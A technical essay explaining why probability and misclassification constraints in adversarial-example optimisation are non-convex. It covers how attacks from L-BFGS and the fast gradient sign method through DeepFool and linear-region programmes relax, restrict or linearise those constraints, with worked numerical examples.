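# Convex approximations of constraints on predicted probabilities in adversarial example optimisation

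## What a constraint on predicted probabilities is, and why it is not convex

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. With images, the usual test case, the change is often too small for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out the effect in neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since wanted to know the smallest change that fools a given model, because a model that needs a larger change is more robust. Finding that change is an optimisation problem with a simple objective, the size of the change, and a difficult constraint on the model's output.

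A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector, and applies a simple non-linear function to every coordinate. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. At the end the network produces one raw score per class, the logit z_k of class k, and the softmax function converts the logits into predicted probabilities:

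p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit, because the exponential is increasing and all classes share the same denominator. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit does not change them.

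Measuring the size of a change δ requires a norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the maximum norm, L∞, is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. Many papers also use "L0", the number of coordinates that change, which is not strictly a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, take no position on which of these is best, and remark that none of them measures human perception perfectly. Pixel values must also stay in their valid range, usually scaled to [0, 1].

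Carlini and Wagner assume that the attacker has the whole model, including its architecture and parameters. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, since one backward pass through the network gives the derivative of a chosen output with respect to every pixel.

### Two ways to pose the problem

In the minimum-norm problem, the attacker looks for the smallest δ such that the classifier's prediction at x + δ differs from the true class y. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls this formulation untargeted because the attacker accepts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class t and tries to make the classifier predict it.

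The other standard problem is to determine whether any δ with norm at most a fixed budget ε produces an error. The share of test inputs that stay correct under every such δ is the model's robust accuracy at ε. If the true minimum distance is known for each input, robust accuracy at any budget can be calculated by counting the inputs whose distance exceeds ε. Each input's distance cannot be recovered from robust accuracy, and results at a single budget can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues moved the L2 budget away from its usual value on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, 17 defended models shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

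Neither quantity is easy to compute exactly. A successful attack finds one adversarial example, and the distance to it is an upper bound on the minimum distance. A poor attack gives a loose upper bound or finds no adversarial example, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

An attacker can require the model's answer to be wrong, set a minimum probability for the target class, or set a maximum probability for the true class. *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (Parker, Dowson and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a minimum of 0.6 for the target class. All three conditions count as probability constraints here, but they behave quite differently.

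### What convexity buys

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two points on it:

f(θa + (1 − θ)b) ≤ θf(a) + (1 − θ)f(b) for every θ between 0 and 1

A function is concave if its negative is convex. The points where a convex function is at most some constant form a convex set, and so do the points where a concave function is at least some constant. A convex optimisation problem minimises a convex function over a convex set.

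The main attraction of convex problems is that every local optimum is global, so a solver cannot get stuck at a worse one. Boyd and Vandenberghe give a short proof in *Convex Optimization*. Suppose a point is the best in its neighbourhood, but a better feasible point exists far away. The segment between them is feasible because the feasible set is convex. The objective is also convex, so it never rises above the chord along that segment. Points arbitrarily close to the first one therefore improve on it, which contradicts the assumption. Reliable algorithms also exist, with running times that grow roughly as the cube of the number of variables or as a similar polynomial.

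If the problem is not convex, one must choose between local and global methods. Local methods are fast, but they need a starting guess and, as Boyd and Vandenberghe note, do not show how far their solution is from the global optimum. A robustness test requires this information. Global methods find the global optimum, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The L1, L2 and maximum norms are convex functions, and the box of valid pixel values is a convex set. With these norms, only the constraint on the output is not convex. The L0 count is also not convex, so attacks that use it have an additional difficulty.

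### The constraints as sets of logits

For now, we ignore the network and treat the logits as the variables. K is the number of classes, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

| Constraint | In terms of the logits | Convex in the logits? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on the target: p_t ≥ τ | Σ_k exp(z_k − z_t) ≤ 1/τ | Yes |
| Target comes first | z_t ≥ z_k for every k | Yes |
| Ceiling on the true class: p_y ≤ τ | Σ_k exp(z_k − z_y) ≥ 1/τ | No, if K ≥ 3 |
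| Some wrong class at least ties with the true one | z_k ≥ z_y for at least one k ≠ y | No, if K ≥ 3 |

The floor is convex because the logarithm of the target's probability is concave:

log p_t = z_t − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The first term is linear. The second subtracts the log-sum-exp function, which is convex because its second derivative in any direction v is Σ_k p_k v_k² − (Σ_k p_k v_k)². This is the variance of the numbers v_k under the probabilities p_k, so it is never negative. Boyd and Vandenberghe reach the same conclusion through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So log p_t is a concave function of the logits, and the logits with log p_t ≥ log τ form a convex set.

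A ceiling on the true class's probability reverses the inequality, so the logits that violate it form a convex set and the logits that satisfy it are everything outside that set. An example with three classes, the first being the true one, shows that the satisfying set need not be convex. The logits (0, 3, −3) and (0, −3, 3) both give the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e³ + e⁻³), about 0.05, but their midpoint (0, 0, 0) gives it 1/3. Both endpoints therefore satisfy a ceiling of 0.1, while the midpoint violates it. An attacker can lower the first class's probability by raising either the second logit or the third, but averaging the two attacks cancels the changes. With only two classes, the satisfying set is convex, since a ceiling on one class is a floor on the other.

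The constraint that an input be misclassified is not convex either, for the same reason. If the first logit in the example is raised to 1, (1, 3, −3) is misclassified as the second class and (1, −3, 3) as the third, but their midpoint (1, 0, 0) gives the correct first class a probability of 0.58.

This non-convexity is easy to handle, though, because misclassification is a union of K − 1 convex sets, one for each wrong class. For wrong class k, the set contains the logits for which k scores at least as high as the true class. It is a half-space, the set on one side of a flat boundary, and half-spaces are convex. The closest point in the union is the closest point in one of these sets, so the attacker can solve one problem per wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation. Class k need not score highest overall, because the input is still misclassified if a third class beats both k and the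 true class.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove the fixed-budget version. They maximise z_k − z_y within the budget for each wrong class k and take the largest result. If it is positive, the corresponding perturbation is an adversarial example; otherwise, none exists within the budget. The split problem is equivalent to the original, and they stress that it "does not constitute a relaxation". *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) sets up the same test under an L1 budget for one chosen wrong class, so a non-positive maximum shows only that no perturbation within the budget makes the network prefer that class to the correct one.

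Running a targeted attack for each other class means solving K − 1 problems instead of one. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a way to approximate this with less computation, though often less accurately. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they sampled only 100 random targets, and a sample may leave out the class that is easiest to reach.

With three or more classes, no finite collection of convex pieces can exactly cover the region that a ceiling allows. The boundary bulges into the allowed region, so a segment between two boundary points generally passes through the forbidden region.

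### Thresholds and first place

A lower bound on the target class's probability p_t does not always make the target the most probable class. If p_t is above 0.5, the other classes together have less than 0.5, so the target must come first. Below 0.5, another class can be more probable. For example, probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 satisfy a lower bound of 0.4 on the second class, but the classifier still predicts the first.

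Carlini and Wagner compare seven objective functions, which they require to be zero or less exactly when the classifier picks the target. One of them, max(0.5 − p_t, 0), reaches zero when the target's probability reaches 0.5. The target then comes first, apart from a possible tie at 0.5. But the target can also come first with a probability of 0.4 when the two other classes have 0.3 each, and the function is then still positive. The smallest perturbation that meets a floor of 0.5 or more on the target's probability is therefore at least as large as the smallest one that puts the target first. A researcher who reports the size of the perturbation that meets the floor as the distance to the decision boundary overstates the model's robustness.

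Similarly, a ceiling on the true class's probability does not always guarantee an error. Consider two outputs over ten classes, adapted from an example by Robey and colleagues. In the first, the true class has a probability of 0.11, one rival has 0.09, and the other eight have 0.10 each. In the second, the true class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51. The true class is much less probable in the first output, yet the classifier is right there and wrong in the second. A ceiling guarantees an error only if it is below 1/K, because some other class must then have a probability above 1/K.

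### From logits back to pixels

The attacker chooses the pixels, and the network computes the logits from them. If the network were a single linear layer, z = Wx + b, a constraint that is convex in the logits would also be convex in the pixels. This follows from a rule in Boyd and Vandenberghe that the inputs an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) sends into a convex set themselves form a convex set. For such a classifier, a lower bound on the target class's probability is a convex constraint on the image, and each of the K − 1 targeted problems is also convex.

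One ReLU layer is enough to spoil it. Take a single input number x, a true class with constant logit z_1 = 1, and a rival with

z_2 = 0.5 · ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(−x)

The rival's logit rises slowly to the right of zero and steeply to the left. It reaches 1 at x = 2 and at x = −0.5, so the adversarial inputs form two separate pieces, x ≥ 2 and x ≤ −0.5. Splitting by class does not help, because there is only one wrong class. Requiring the rival's probability to be at least 0.6 is a convex constraint in the logits, but it also gives two pieces in x: x ≥ 2.81 and x ≤ −0.70. From a starting point of x = 0.1, the nearest adversarial input is −0.5, at a distance of 0.6. A local method that follows the gradient of the rival's logit goes right instead and stops at 2, at a distance of 1.9. Nothing in the neighbourhood of 2 shows that a closer adversarial input exists.

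Carlini and Wagner explain the difficulty by calling the misclassification constraint "highly non-linear". That is true, but non-linearity alone does not explain the difficulty, since the floor on p_t is also non-linear in the logits and still convex. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) is more precise, attributing the constraint's non-convexity to the non-convexity of the classifier's decision function.

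*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for proving properties of ReLU networks, showed that this task is NP-complete even for simple properties. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. For some kinds of network, one can write the minimum-norm problem as a mixed-integer programme, which has both integer and continuous variables, and solve it exactly. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), this takes too much computation for large, normally trained networks. This difficulty motivates replacing the constraint with a convex one.

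### Relaxation, restriction and linearisation

A convex replacement for the constraint can allow points that the original excludes, or exclude points that the original allows. *A General System for Heuristic Solution of Convex Problems over Nonconvex Sets* (Diamond, Takapoui and Boyd, 2016) defines both kinds of error for general problems.

The feasible set of a relaxation contains the true one. Minimising over a larger set cannot raise the minimum, so the relaxation's optimum is a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. If that bound exceeds ε, the model provably has no adversarial example within ε of this input. The point that the solver returns may not be an adversarial example, but if it is, it is the closest one.

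A restriction's feasible set lies inside the true one, so any solution the solver returns is a real adversarial example, and its size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. If the solver finds no solution, adversarial examples may still exist in the part of the true set that the restriction left out. Diamond and colleagues observe that when the lower bound from a relaxation equals the upper bound from a restriction, the problem is solved exactly.

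*Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets* (Lee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) gives a general lemma for constructing relaxations and restrictions, although its subject is electricity grids. If the constraint is h ≤ 0, replacing h with a convex function that is never above it gives a relaxation, and replacing h with a convex function that is never below it gives a restriction. For an attack that targets one rival class, h is the margin m, the true class's score minus the rival's, and an input is adversarial when m is negative (or zero, if ties count).

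Linearisation is a cheaper replacement and by far the most common in attacks. It takes the value of the margin at the input, adds the gradient times the change, and requires

m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ ≤ 0

Linearising the margin constraint gives a single linear inequality, which is always convex and requires computing only one gradient. If the margin is convex in the input, its tangent lies below it everywhere, so the linearised constraint is a relaxation. It is a restriction if the margin is concave, because the tangent then lies above the margin.

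The one-dimensional network above has a concave margin, 1 − z_2. Linearising it at x = 0.1 allows only x ≥ 2, which is inside the true set but misses the closer half of it. For a convex margin, suppose the true class has logit |x − 3|, which two ReLUs can compute, and the rival class has constant logit 1. The adversarial inputs run from 2 to 4, but linearising the margin at x = 0 allows every x ≥ 2, including x = 10, where the classifier is correct.

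For a linear classifier with a softmax, linearising log p_t ≥ log τ enlarges the feasible set (a relaxation), while linearising log p_y ≤ log τ shrinks it (a restriction). A deep network's margin is usually convex in some regions and concave in others, so its linearisation can include harmless inputs and also exclude adversarial ones. The attacker therefore has to run the classifier on the solution to check it. If the classifier gets it wrong, the solution is an adversarial example, and the size of its perturbation is an upper bound on the smallest one that works.

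Papers on attacks use these terms loosely. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, linearise the misclassification constraint, replace the requirement that the perturbation be imperceptible with a bound on its norm, and call the two steps "gradient and norm relaxations". *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses the same phrase. Robey and colleagues instead use "relaxation" to mean replacing the classification error with a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that is easier to optimise.

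Whether the linearisation is a true relaxation matters most when the linearised problem has no solution. If it were a true relaxation, this would prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. In the one-dimensional network, again starting at x = 0.1 and with a budget of 1, the linearised constraint requires a step of 1.9, so the linearised problem has no solution. But a step of 0.6 to the left is enough to change the network's answer.

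## From penalty terms to linear constraints, 2013 to 2015

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tried to solve the targeted minimum-norm problem for the L2 norm, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. The predicted label has no useful gradient, because it stays the same almost everywhere and then jumps. They therefore moved the label constraint into the objective as a penalty:

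minimise c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with x + δ in [0, 1]

Szegedy et al. (2013) searched for adversarial examples by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss for the target class. For a softmax classifier, this loss is normally the cross-entropy, −log p_t, which falls as the target's predicted probability p_t rises. They minimised the sum with a version of L-BFGS that keeps every variable within bounds. L-BFGS is a general-purpose method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

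Increasing the weight c makes the perturbation smaller, but if c is too large, the label may not change. The best choice is therefore the largest c whose solution still has the target label. The paper describes a line search for the "minimum c", which cannot be right when c multiplies the norm. Carlini and Wagner restate the aim as finding the c that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that a later variant uses binary search. The attack is slow with either search because each value of c requires a new L-BFGS run.

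Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would be exact for convex losses. With a convex loss, L-BFGS can find the global minimum for each c, which is the smallest perturbation that brings the loss that low, and varying c covers all loss levels. With a neural network, L-BFGS may stop at a local minimum, and the smallest perturbation for a given loss level may not be the minimiser for any c.

With three or more classes, the penalty method can miss the smallest adversarial perturbation even when the loss is convex. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, and the target's logit exceeds the true class's by δ₁ − 1 and a third class's by δ₂ + 1. The smallest perturbation that puts the target first is (1, 0), with length 1. But the loss also falls when the third class becomes less probable, so the penalty method increases δ₂ too and first reaches the target label at about (1, 0.28), with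 length 1.04. This error doesn't occur with two classes, because the target comes first exactly when its loss is at most log 2.

On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, the attack reduced a small sigmoid network's training accuracy to 0% with an average distortion (root-mean-square change per pixel) of 0.058. The distortion required for three linear softmax classifiers was 0.062, 0.10 and 0.14, rising with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The linear classifiers' losses are convex, so their figures should be close to the true minimum, while the sigmoid network's figure is an upper bound that could be loose. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, although it was more than fifteen times as large.

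### The linearity hypothesis and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples arise from the high non-linearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Take a linear score w · x with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude a. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εan. If a = 0.1, changing every input by only 0.01 raises the score by 0.8 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and by 150 for a colour image with 150,528 pixel values. ReLU networks are piecewise linear by design, which makes them easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues expected the same easily computed perturbation to damage them too.

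To find it, they replaced the training loss J with its linearisation at the input:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g · δ, where g = ∇J(x)

The attacker maximises this over the maximum-norm ball, in which each coordinate of δ lies between −ε and ε. The product g · δ is a sum of separate terms g_i δ_i, one per pixel, and each term is largest when δ_i = ε sign(g_i). The solution is therefore

δ = ε sign(∇J(x))

and the linearised loss rises by ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method. It is the exact solution of a convex problem, requires one gradient, and involves no search over a weight. The same argument over an L2 ball gives a step of length ε along the gradient itself.

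Unlike the minimum-norm problem, the convex problem sets a fixed limit on the perturbation's size and does not require the label to change, so the step may be longer than necessary or fail to change the label. Its solution maximises the true loss only in special cases such as two-class logistic regression, where the loss is an increasing function of a linear score. With ε = 0.25, a logistic regression model's error rate at telling threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%.

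The original attack caused high error rates with little computation. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the error rate was 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% and an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers. These error rates are lower bounds on what a better attack could cause at the same ε. The maxout network may have withstood 10.6% of the MNIST attacks only because a single linear step went in a poor direction.

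Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the hypothesis. Their main objection is that the original score w · x also grows with the number of inputs, so the perturbation does not grow relative to it. They trained linear classifiers to tell threes from sevens at 28 × 28 and at 200 × 200 pixels, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took L2 perturbations of 4.6 and 31 respectively. Both come to 0.16 per pixel after rounding, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many pixels.

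They also constructed a linear classification problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is entirely black or white, depending on the class. A linear classifier learns to use only the right half, so following its gradient turns a black half grey and then white, and the resulting image does belong to the other class. They propose instead that adversarial examples arise where the decision boundary is tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary, which brings it close to the data. A follow-up, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes this tilt.

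The resolution test is good evidence against dimension alone as the cause of adversarial examples, but it favours the objection because enlarging an image mostly repeats its pixels, so w · x grows in proportion to n. If the extra inputs were independent and their weights had random signs, w · x would typically grow only as √n, and the perturbation's effect would grow faster. This dispute is about why adversarial examples exist. A linearised attack requires only the weaker condition that the network is nearly linear between the input and the decision boundary.

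### The first-order distance

The next step was to linearise the condition for a label change and minimise the perturbation. Let m > 0 be the margin of the true class over one rival at x, and let g be the margin's gradient. The problem becomes

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m + g · δ ≤ 0

The dual norm ‖g‖_* is the largest value of g · u over all u with norm at most 1. A perturbation δ can therefore lower the linearised margin by at most ‖g‖_* ‖δ‖. It has to lower it by m, so

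‖δ‖ ≥ m / ‖g‖_*

Some direction attains the maximum in the definition of the dual norm, and a step of length m / ‖g‖_* in the opposite direction satisfies the constraint. This step attains the bound, so its length is the first-order distance.

| Norm of δ | First-order distance | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | m / ‖g‖₂ | −m g / ‖g‖₂² |
| L∞ | m / ‖g‖₁ | −m sign(g) / ‖g‖₁ |
| L1 | m / ‖g‖_∞ | −m / g_i in the pixel i with the largest absolute gradient, zero elsewhere |

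The L∞ row has the same form as the fast gradient sign method, except that the margin replaces the loss and sets the step length. With several rival classes, the attacker computes the distance for each and takes the smallest. If the scores are linear in the input and the pixel range is ignored, that minimum is the true distance to the decision boundary.

*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, which later placed these attacks in one general convex programme, suggests averaging the first-order distance over a test set as a measure of robustness. The average takes little compute because it doesn't require finding any adversarial examples, but this also means that the distances are never checked against actual ones. In the one-dimensional network of the previous section, the first-order distance at x = 0.1 is 1.9, about three times the true distance of 0.6.

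### Huang and colleagues: one step on the probabilities

In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) proposed this construction to find adversarial examples for training. They linearised the network's output, solved the problem above for every wrong class, and kept the smallest perturbation. They proved that this is the smallest perturbation that changes the linearised network's predicted class. They took only one step, without linearising again at the new point.

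Huang and colleagues linearised the output of the softmax layer, so their constraint is on predicted probabilities, not logits. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the method in the same way. Probabilities and logits give the same decision boundary but different gradients. For a linear classifier with two classes, linearising the logits gives the exact distance to the boundary, while linearising the probabilities overestimates it. This hardly affected Huang and colleagues' experiments, because they kept only the direction of the perturbation and rescaled it to a fixed length.

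Huang and colleagues compared three perturbation directions at an L2 length of 1.5 on a small MNIST network with an accuracy of 97.7%. Accuracy fell to 28.7% with the sign of the loss gradient, to 20.1% with the loss gradient itself, and to 7.4% with the linearised probabilities. The sign step is optimal for the maximum norm, so a comparison in L2 puts it at a disadvantage. On LeNet, a convolutional network, the linearised probabilities had almost no advantage over the loss gradient (50.1% accuracy against 51.9%). They also take K times as much computation for K classes, because each class needs its own gradient, and Huang and colleagues used the loss gradient when they trained their networks.

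### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, repeat the linearisation until the label changes. Write f_k for the score of class k and y for the class that the network predicts at the start. The L2 version works as follows:

1. At the current point, compute every score and its gradient. For each rival k, this gives the margin m_k = f_y − f_k and its gradient g_k.
2. Linearise each margin. The points where the linearised margin is zero form a hyperplane at distance m_k / ‖g_k‖₂.
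3. Move to the closest point on the nearest hyperplane, by adding −m_k g_k / ‖g_k‖₂² to the current point.
4. If the network still predicts y, go back to step 1 and compute new gradients.
5. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

The final multiplication is necessary because the iteration often converges to a point on the boundary, where two classes tie. For other norms, the distances and steps come from the corresponding rows of the table above. The projection does not require pixels to stay in [0, 1], though some later projection attacks do.

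The paper calls f_k the classifier's output for class k, which could mean the logit or the probability. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepFool as linearising the class probabilities. The example below uses logits.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the logits of three classes are 3, 2 and 1, with gradients (1, −1), (1.3, −0.6) and (−2, 3). The classifier predicts class 1.

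| Rival | Margin | Gradient of the margin | Its L2 norm | First-order distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 1 | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Class 3 | 2 | (3, −4) | 5 | 0.4 |

Class 2 has the second-highest logit, but the boundary with class 3 is five times closer because the class 3 margin changes much faster. DeepFool therefore moves by −2 · (3, −4) / 25 = (−0.24, 0.32). The linearised logits are then 2.44, 1.50 and 2.44, so classes 1 and 3 tie.

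The real network is not linear, so class 1 may still lead at the new point. Suppose it leads class 3, still the nearest rival, by 0.25, and the gradient of the margin is now (4, −3). The next step is (−0.04, 0.03), which brings the total perturbation to (−0.28, 0.35), with a length of 0.448. If this puts the image on the boundary, multiplying the total by 1.02 moves the image across, and DeepFool returns a perturbation of length 0.457.

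### How much smaller the perturbations were

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the L2 norm of each perturbation as a fraction of the image's own norm and averaged it over the test set:

| Network and data | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
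| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

DeepFool's perturbations are 3.5 to 25 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The fast gradient sign method used the same ε for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. It was also designed for the maximum norm. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods in that norm on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times smaller.

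DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than the L-BFGS attack and took 1.1 seconds per image on the Network in Network model, where the L-BFGS attack took more than 50. It usually needed fewer than three iterations. Researchers still use DeepFool to push images quickly to the decision boundary, for example in Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*.

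A poor approximation can also mislead researchers about how well a defence works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network in Network model further on fast gradient sign examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Estimates from the fast gradient sign method overstated the effect of this training compared with those from DeepFool, and they did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass.

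### Why DeepFool has no guarantee

With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding a zero of the margin, and it can fail in the same ways. Suppose a margin in one dimension equals 0.5 + |x − 1| near the input and becomes negative only farther away. From x = 0, where the margin is 1.5 and the slope is −1, the first step leads to 1.5. There the margin is 1 and the slope is +1, so the next step leads to 0.5. At 0.5 the margin is also 1 but the slope is −1, so the iteration returns to 1.5. It keeps alternating between these two points and never reaches the adversarial inputs.

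*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives conditions under which DeepFool converges to a boundary point in the two-class case. The margin must be continuously differentiable, its gradient must not change too quickly or become too small, and the starting point must be close enough to a boundary point. A ReLU network does not meet the first condition because its gradient changes abruptly from one linear region to the next.

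Even when DeepFool reaches the boundary, it may not reach the boundary point nearest the original image. Each step takes the shortest path from the current point to the linearised boundary, but the aim is to minimise the distance from the original image. The original paper acknowledges that the algorithm is greedy and may miss the optimum. In the one-dimensional network, DeepFool stops at 2 and misses the closer adversarial input at −0.5.

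If limits on pixel values are ignored, the smallest perturbation must end on the boundary and, where the boundary is smooth, be perpendicular to it. If it met the boundary at another angle, moving its endpoint along the boundary would shorten it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked DeepFool's perturbations for both properties on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a convolutional network. When they gradually shrank the perturbations, the share that still fooled the network dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length, so many had gone well past the boundary. This can happen when the margin is concave along the step, because the step is then too long and DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, without going back. Many of the perturbations were also not perpendicular to the boundary.

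The two-pixel example has the second fault. Its total perturbation, (−0.28, 0.35), is about 14 degrees away from the last gradient's direction. If the boundary is flat in that area, its closest point is 0.434 from the original image, compared with 0.448 for the point that DeepFool reached.

SuperDeepFool adds a correction that DeepFool lacks. After DeepFool finds an adversarial point, SuperDeepFool projects the total perturbation onto the gradient at that point, which makes the perturbation perpendicular to the local linear approximation of the boundary. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, DeepFool starts again from the new point. On a CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the median L2 perturbation from 0.15 to 0.10 and increased the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. DeepFool's median perturbation was therefore at least 50% larger than the network's true median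 distance to the boundary.

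## Exact linear programmes inside one linear region, 2016 to 2020

DeepFool does not check whether its linearisation still holds at the point it steps to. An attacker can check this in a ReLU network, because the network is exactly affine around almost every input. As long as no unit switches between passing on its input and outputting zero, the network only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds fixed vectors.

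### Where the linearisation is exact

Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W_1, W_2 and W_3, and added vectors b_1, b_2 and b_3. A hidden unit is active if its ReLU receives a positive number. Let S_1 and S_2 be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit in their layer and a 0 for each inactive one. The logits are then

z = W_3 S_2 (W_2 S_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3

With S_1 and S_2 fixed, this has the form z = Vx + a, where V = W_3 S_2 W_2 S_1 W_1 and the rows of V are the gradients of the logits. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) gives the formula for any depth and describes the inputs for which it holds. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, which requires the input to its ReLU to be at least zero if the unit is active and at most zero if not. Together the inequalities define a polytope, a convex set with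 flat faces, which is one linear region of the network.

Convolutions, average pooling and test-time batch normalisation are affine, so they add no inequalities. Max pooling outputs the largest entry in each group, so it needs inequalities that keep the same entry largest.

Inside a region, requiring the target class t to have the highest logit gives K − 1 linear inequalities, z_t ≥ z_k. Requiring a minimum predicted probability, p_t ≥ τ, gives a constraint that is convex, as it is for a linear classifier, but not linear. A linear programme can still guarantee this minimum through a stricter condition, that the target's logit exceed every other logit by at least log((K − 1)τ / (1 − τ)). With ten classes and τ = 0.6, the required difference is 2.6.

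A network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active units, but *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) points out that many of these patterns are extremely rare or occur only far outside the range of real inputs. In *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) prove that two regions with a common face generally differ in the state of exactly one unit.

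### Keeping one branch of every disjunction

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, use a single linear region to measure robustness. They define a classifier's pointwise robustness at an input as the maximum-norm distance to the nearest input with a different label. They summarise a test set with two statistics. The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose pointwise robustness is at most ε, and the adversarial severity is the average pointwise robustness of those inputs, so a smaller severity is worse. They set ε to 20 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

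They first write the problem exactly, with variables for the output of every layer. A fully connected layer gives linear equations. A ReLU that receives u and outputs h gives a disjunction:

(u ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (u ≥ 0 and h = u)

Each branch is convex, but the two together are not, and an exact solver may have to try exponentially many combinations of branches. Bastani and colleagues instead run the network on the starting image x* and keep, for every unit, the branch that holds there. (Their displayed formula for this step swaps the two outputs, though the disjunction above it is correct.) This leaves a linear programme, which minimises r subject to four sets of constraints:

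- every pixel of x is within r of the same pixel of x*;
- every fully connected or convolutional layer satisfies its equations;
- every active unit has u ≥ 0 and h = u, and every inactive one has u ≤ 0 and h = 0;
- the target's logit is at least as large as every other logit.

Dropping a branch can only shrink the feasible set, so the result is what Bastani and colleagues call a "convex restriction". Its solutions are therefore real adversarial examples, apart from ties at the boundary, but the distance r can be too large for three reasons. First, a closer adversarial example may lie in another region. Second, Bastani and colleagues try only one target, the class with the second-highest score, and the DeepFool example above showed that another class can be closer. Third, if the region contains no input with the target label, the programme has no solution and the image counts as robust.

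If the linear region around the input is large enough to contain the first-order step, the linear programme returns the first-order distance to the target, and a single gradient would have been enough. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows for a two-class network that a step of about the margin divided by the gradient's norm then gives an adversarial example. If the step would leave the region, the first-order formula no longer applies. The programme still restricts the perturbation to the region, so its solution, if one exists, is a longer perturbation that stays inside.

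A convolutional network has thousands of units, and most of their inequalities have no effect on the solution. Bastani and colleagues therefore solve the programme with only the equations, add whichever inequalities the solution violates, and repeat until it violates none. Each intermediate programme is a relaxation of the full one, so the final solution is optimal for the full programme. In the worst case the procedure adds every inequality, but in practice it took about 1.5 seconds per MNIST image, compared with more than two minutes for solving the full programme directly.

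### Robustness measured with the attack used in training

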